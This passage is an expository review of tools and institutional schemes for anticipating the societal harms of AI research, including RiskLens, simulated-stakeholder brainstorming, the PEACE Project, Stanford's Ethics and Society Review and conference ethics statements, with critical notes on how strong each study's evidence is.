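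RiskLens can find useful cases from unrelated fields. For a digital wallet, it recommended an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. Comparing the descriptions alone turned up a dispute over training images instead. For each incident it recommends, RiskLens also generates a scenario of how something similar could happen with the new product and suggests precautions.

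In the user study, 21 people familiar with AI drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, explored RiskLens, and could then revise the diagram. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness, feasibility and confidence. Tang and colleagues point out that the study had no control condition. Most people would probably prefer their second draft after a session of up to two hours, even without RiskLens, and greater confidence helps only if the plan is better.

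In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) of Nokia Bell Labs use a language model to simulate stakeholders. The process starts with five roles, such as developer and regulator, and the model suggests others who influence the technology or are affected by it, such as parents and pharmacists. Each simulated stakeholder proposes risks after receiving those of its neighbours in a network. The system can then prioritise risks from stakeholders who connect otherwise separate groups, on the theory that they notice what specialists miss.

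Zhou and colleagues tried this on companion chatbots. Experts rated the resulting risks about 1.1 points more novel on a five-point scale than those from a single prompt to a language model. But the experts rated only risks that matched ones human practitioners had already thought of in workshops. A simulated parent's worry that relying on a chatbot would hinder social development got the top novelty score, though Zhou and colleagues admit that this harm was already in the literature.

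Their test with people is more convincing because it had a control group. They randomly assigned 11 teams, 40 young chatbot users in all, to start from one of two equally long lists of risks, one by the practitioners and the other by the simulated stakeholders. Each team then worked out what might follow from these risks, and what might follow from that. The six teams with the simulated stakeholders' list identified more risks than the other five, especially systemic risks and risks that arise from how people interact with chatbots. This is better evidence than the BLIP studies that the examples people start from affect the ideas they then come up with. But the participants used chatbots rather than built them, so they had no design of their own to change.

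## Institutional programmes: voluntary support and required review

Reinecke's group did not expect BLIP alone to change how researchers work. Pang, Grossman and colleagues (2023) end their position paper with a plan to change the culture of the whole Allen School, which has more than 90 faculty members, through the PEACE Project (Proactively Exploring and Addressing Consequences and Ethics). The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the project through award 2315937, a five-year grant from its Ethical and Responsible Research programme, with Reinecke as principal investigator.

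### The PEACE Project

The plan in 2023 was to offer researchers several kinds of help and let them choose what to use. They could read case studies of past harm from every subfield, including how people had dealt with it. They could brainstorm with Artefact's tarot cards or a guided stakeholder analysis, a method from value sensitive design for identifying the people a technology affects, directly or indirectly. Researchers with further questions could consult an ethics board of faculty from across the university. Five people had agreed to serve, and according to the Allen School the board's expertise includes law, bioethics, science and technology studies, and gender studies. The board gives advice but cannot approve or stop a project.

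The plan centres on the PEACE Report, in which a team records possible harms and what it could do about them. In an invented example, a doctoral student, an undergraduate and their adviser want to build a phone app that detects flu outbreaks in student halls by listening for coughs.

Before writing any code, the team reads case studies, perhaps including the Carnegie Mellon dispute over sensors, and each member adds possible harms to the report. The undergraduate, who lives in a hall, points out that the microphone will pick up roommates who never installed the app. The team decides to analyse the sound on the phone and delete it at once, a change that is easy to make at this stage. Some months later, a pilot study shows that the app repeatedly classifies one student's asthma as flu. The team adds this to the report and worries that the university might send such students home. It consults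 the ethics board, where a lawyer asks who could demand the data. The team then drops alerts about individuals and gives only a weekly total for each building. When it submits a paper, it bases the impact statement on the report or attaches the report in full, so that anyone who wants to adapt the app can see which problems remain.

All of this would be optional, so the same team could fill in the report once, show it to nobody and build the app as it had first planned.

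Pang and colleagues took the idea for the PEACE Report from preregistration, in which researchers state their hypotheses and methods before they run a study. Preregistration works because researchers can't quietly change the plan afterwards to fit their results. A team can update its PEACE Report at any time, so the report would offer a similar check only if the team kept dated versions, which Pang and colleagues don't mention. Researchers could also use old versions to study how often early predictions of harm come true.

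Pang and colleagues call their approach "more carrot than stick". They planned to encourage students and faculty to include their reports in annual reviews, to present the materials in seminars for new doctoral students and undergraduate researchers, and to hold regular sessions for faculty. They also wanted to try prizes for the most comprehensive and reflective report. The annual review is probably the stronger incentive, because people already have to prepare for it. A prize for comprehensiveness could favour a team that listed thirty harms and changed nothing over a team that found one grave harm and redesigned its system.

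They acknowledged that they did not know whether the approach would give researchers enough support, how many would adopt it, or whether success at Washington would carry over to other institutions. They planned to evaluate it in the Allen School first, then extend it to other parts of the university, and finally turn the findings into guidelines for other institutions and companies.

### What has become of the project

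The most visible results so far are tools. Of the three systems in Pang's 2026 dissertation, *Supporting Societal Impact Ideation through LLM-Powered System Design*, PeaceBot comes closest to the brainstorming aid in the plan. But there seems to be no published evaluation of the department-wide programme, nor any report of how many teams have written a PEACE Report, how many have consulted the ethics board, or whether any changed a design as a result.

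It is also unclear whether the grant is still running. The five-year grant would normally run until about 2028, but NSF had terminated 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion by 21 May 2025, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks these cuts, reports that NSF has not updated its public list since June 2025 and that suspended grants do not appear in such public records. A grant that is not on the list may therefore have been terminated or suspended.

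Reinecke and Pang have also addressed governance outside the university, co-organising a workshop at the 2025 CHI conference on sociotechnical AI governance and what human-computer interaction research can contribute to it.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University has run a stricter scheme since 2020. Researchers who win a grant from its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) must complete an Ethics and Society Review before they receive the money. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* that they tied the review to funding because most AI research at Stanford proceeds without an IRB review, but researchers are often looking for money.

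Applicants submit a statement of one to several pages with their proposal. They first describe the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. Bernstein and colleagues added this second part because some early applicants had named risks only to argue that they were unlikely. Others wrote about the safety of study participants instead of risks to society, a confusion that Deng and colleagues also found in industry.

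The funding programme judges the proposals on merit and sends the ones it wants to support to an interdisciplinary faculty panel. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from its broad field and one from a contrasting discipline, and rate their concern from one to five. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It then either recommends funding or asks the researchers to respond to its comments, and the exchange continues until the panel is satisfied. As a last resort it can recommend against a grant, though the funding programme has the final say.

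One of the larger projects was to build AI tutoring systems for schools. The panel asked how the tutors would assist teachers instead of replacing them, and whether the data would come from a varied group of students. It also warned that a system trained to maximise long-term engagement might learn to focus on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglect those at risk of dropping out, who are often poorer. The researchers promised to design for classrooms with a teacher present and to test the system on diverse groups. They had less to offer on the engagement problem, saying that solving it was one of the aims of the research and promising to work with experts on educational equity.

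In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten seed proposals, 39% of the total, for further exchange. Three of the seed proposals went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects, and 23 responded. Of these, 58% felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Bernstein and colleagues also interviewed 16 researchers and found that they wanted even more guidance on how to think through ethical and social problems.

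The teams that had to respond to the panel cannot account for the whole 58%, because even if all ten answered the survey, they would make up only 43% of the projects in it. Some of the other teams may have changed their plans while writing the statement or after reading the panel's comments, which every team received. Others may have answered favourably out of politeness to the colleagues who run the process.

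The survey drew so few answers that the 95% confidence interval for the share of researchers influenced by the review extends from 37% to 77%. People who did not answer may have found the review less useful, but even if it had influenced none of them, the share would still be more than a third. A bigger weakness is that Bernstein and colleagues did not know what the researchers thought or did about ethics beforehand. Some had applied for the grant because of the review, so they may have been unusually receptive. The survey also left out the six large projects, all of which had to respond to the panel.

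An influence on the design of real projects is still more than the BLIP studies could show. However, the evaluation does not establish whether the changes prevented any harm. The tutoring team, for example, passed the review because of what it promised to do. Bernstein and colleagues planned to check on projects through grant holders' annual reports, but their evaluation came too early to include the results.

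By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers and $67 million in research funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024). The panel most often raised concerns about bias (80% of projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%). These figures don't include a new survey or a count of designs that changed.

One later case suggests that a compulsory review can lead to more than compliance. A team wanted to build an algorithm to predict the toxicity of new chemicals. While working through the examples in the statement's instructions, its members realised that someone could use the algorithm to develop poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The team consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and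 voluntarily returned to the panel for more help. The review's organisers then began developing a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine. Stanford HAI gives this example in a letter urging NSF to add potential harm to its own review of proposals, so it was presumably one of the more successful cases.

### Impact statements at conferences

Conferences can reach many more researchers than a university's grant programme, but usually too late to affect a project's design. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required a statement on broader impact in 2020. A year later it relaxed the rule and moved the question of negative effects into a general checklist. Deng and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2020 statements by Ashurst and others, which found that authors had struggled with the task and that their reflections varied in quality. Other AI conferences have adopted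 similar requirements.

Reviewers, too, tend to concentrate on the process of research. FAccT (2025), a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, reports that reviewers and area chairs flagged 45 papers for possible ethical concerns that year. The most common reason was that a study with human participants did not mention approval by an ethics committee. This check is useful, but it doesn't address how a technology might affect society.

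The most detailed recent evidence comes from computer security. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) examined 99 calls for papers from the field's four leading conferences and interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers. They also searched papers published from 2000 to 2024 for ethics-related words. These were almost absent until the late 2000s but appeared in 22.3% of the papers from 2024.

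USENIX Security, one of the four, first mentioned research ethics in its call for papers in 2013, in a single sentence. In 2025 it required an ethics section in every paper. The rule surprised many authors, and the conference rejected over 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. One senior researcher who had chaired a programme committee said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it".

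More than half of the interviewees said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their research. One had thought harder about ethics for USENIX than for any other conference and now uses those reflections as a starting point for new papers. But two junior researchers admitted to copying the text from other papers or having a language model write it. Some who worked in areas such as cryptography did not know what to write. A senior researcher compared requiring these sections to requiring complex passwords, which leads people to reuse them.

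Hantke and colleagues warn that researchers who care about ethics were probably more willing to talk to them, so copying may be more common than the interviews suggest. The interviews also covered more than undesirable consequences for society, as did Sri Ramulu and colleagues' interviews. A compulsory section makes it harder to tell which authors are concerned about ethics. Hantke and colleagues left 2025 out of their keyword search because, until then, most authors had mentioned ethics only if they or a reviewer wanted to.

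Three of the four conferences now have research ethics committees, which question authors whose papers reviewers have flagged and advise the programme chairs. Their review still comes too late to prevent a harmful study. The committees also don't always agree. One interviewee had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one of the four conferences and accepted at another.

### Should review be compulsory?

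The main argument for requiring review is that voluntary programmes miss the researchers who most need them. Bernstein and colleagues note that checklists and drop-in advice help only researchers who choose to use them. A participant in the security study made the same point about compulsory ethics sections, saying that the papers with the worst problems come from authors who "don't realize that ethics is applicable". Such authors are unlikely to open a PEACE Report voluntarily.

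The ethics board faces a similar difficulty. Two senior security researchers recalled a service that advised authors on ethical questions about their papers. The organisers closed it because hardly anyone was interested. Washington's board may do better, since its members are colleagues on the same campus and can help long before a paper exists. Three of the junior researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed wanted to discuss ideas with an ethics committee early, though they might not ask for advice when facing a deadline.

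Reinecke replies that people need a "low-friction, low-stakes mechanism" for finding out how others might use or misuse a technology. If a grant depends on the answer, researchers have a reason to understate the risks, as Stanford's first applicants did. They can be candid in a voluntary report. The report can also cover work that Stanford does not review, such as a virtual reality project with outside funding, and a team can return to it whenever its plans change. These advantages depend on people using the report, and no published figures show that they do.

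Supporters of compulsory review can also answer the charge of box-ticking. At Stanford, a panel reads the statement and can send it back, so an applicant who copies a paragraph from another proposal may soon have to answer questions about it. Conferences could do more of this, and one senior security researcher thought reviewers' comments would eventually end copied ethics sections. But comments alone may not be enough, since few of the authors Nishi and colleagues studied did much in response to them. Stanford's panel, by contrast, comments before the work begins and before the university releases the money.

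This attention takes a lot of work. Each proposal had two readers, so the first 41 required at least 82 readings, before any replies or meetings. Panellists also tended to judge proposals when the organisers wanted them to coach. Stanford HAI acknowledges that adding such a review takes time and expertise. Security conferences would find it even harder, since their submissions have more than doubled since 2020. At least four of the senior researchers in the security study thought their ethics committees lacked the resources to advise authors early.

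This evidence suggests that a requirement can get every team to start considering undesirable consequences, but the quality of that work depends on whether a knowledgeable person responds while the design can still change. The PEACE Project planned for such responses but let each team decide whether to start. Its proposed link with annual reviews could prompt more teams to do so. The Allen School could require every research group to keep a report and discuss it with one outsider each year, while barring the contents from decisions on pay and promotion so that people have less reason to hide risks. It could introduce the rule in randomly chosen groups first, and compare how many of them change a design with how many do so under the voluntary scheme.
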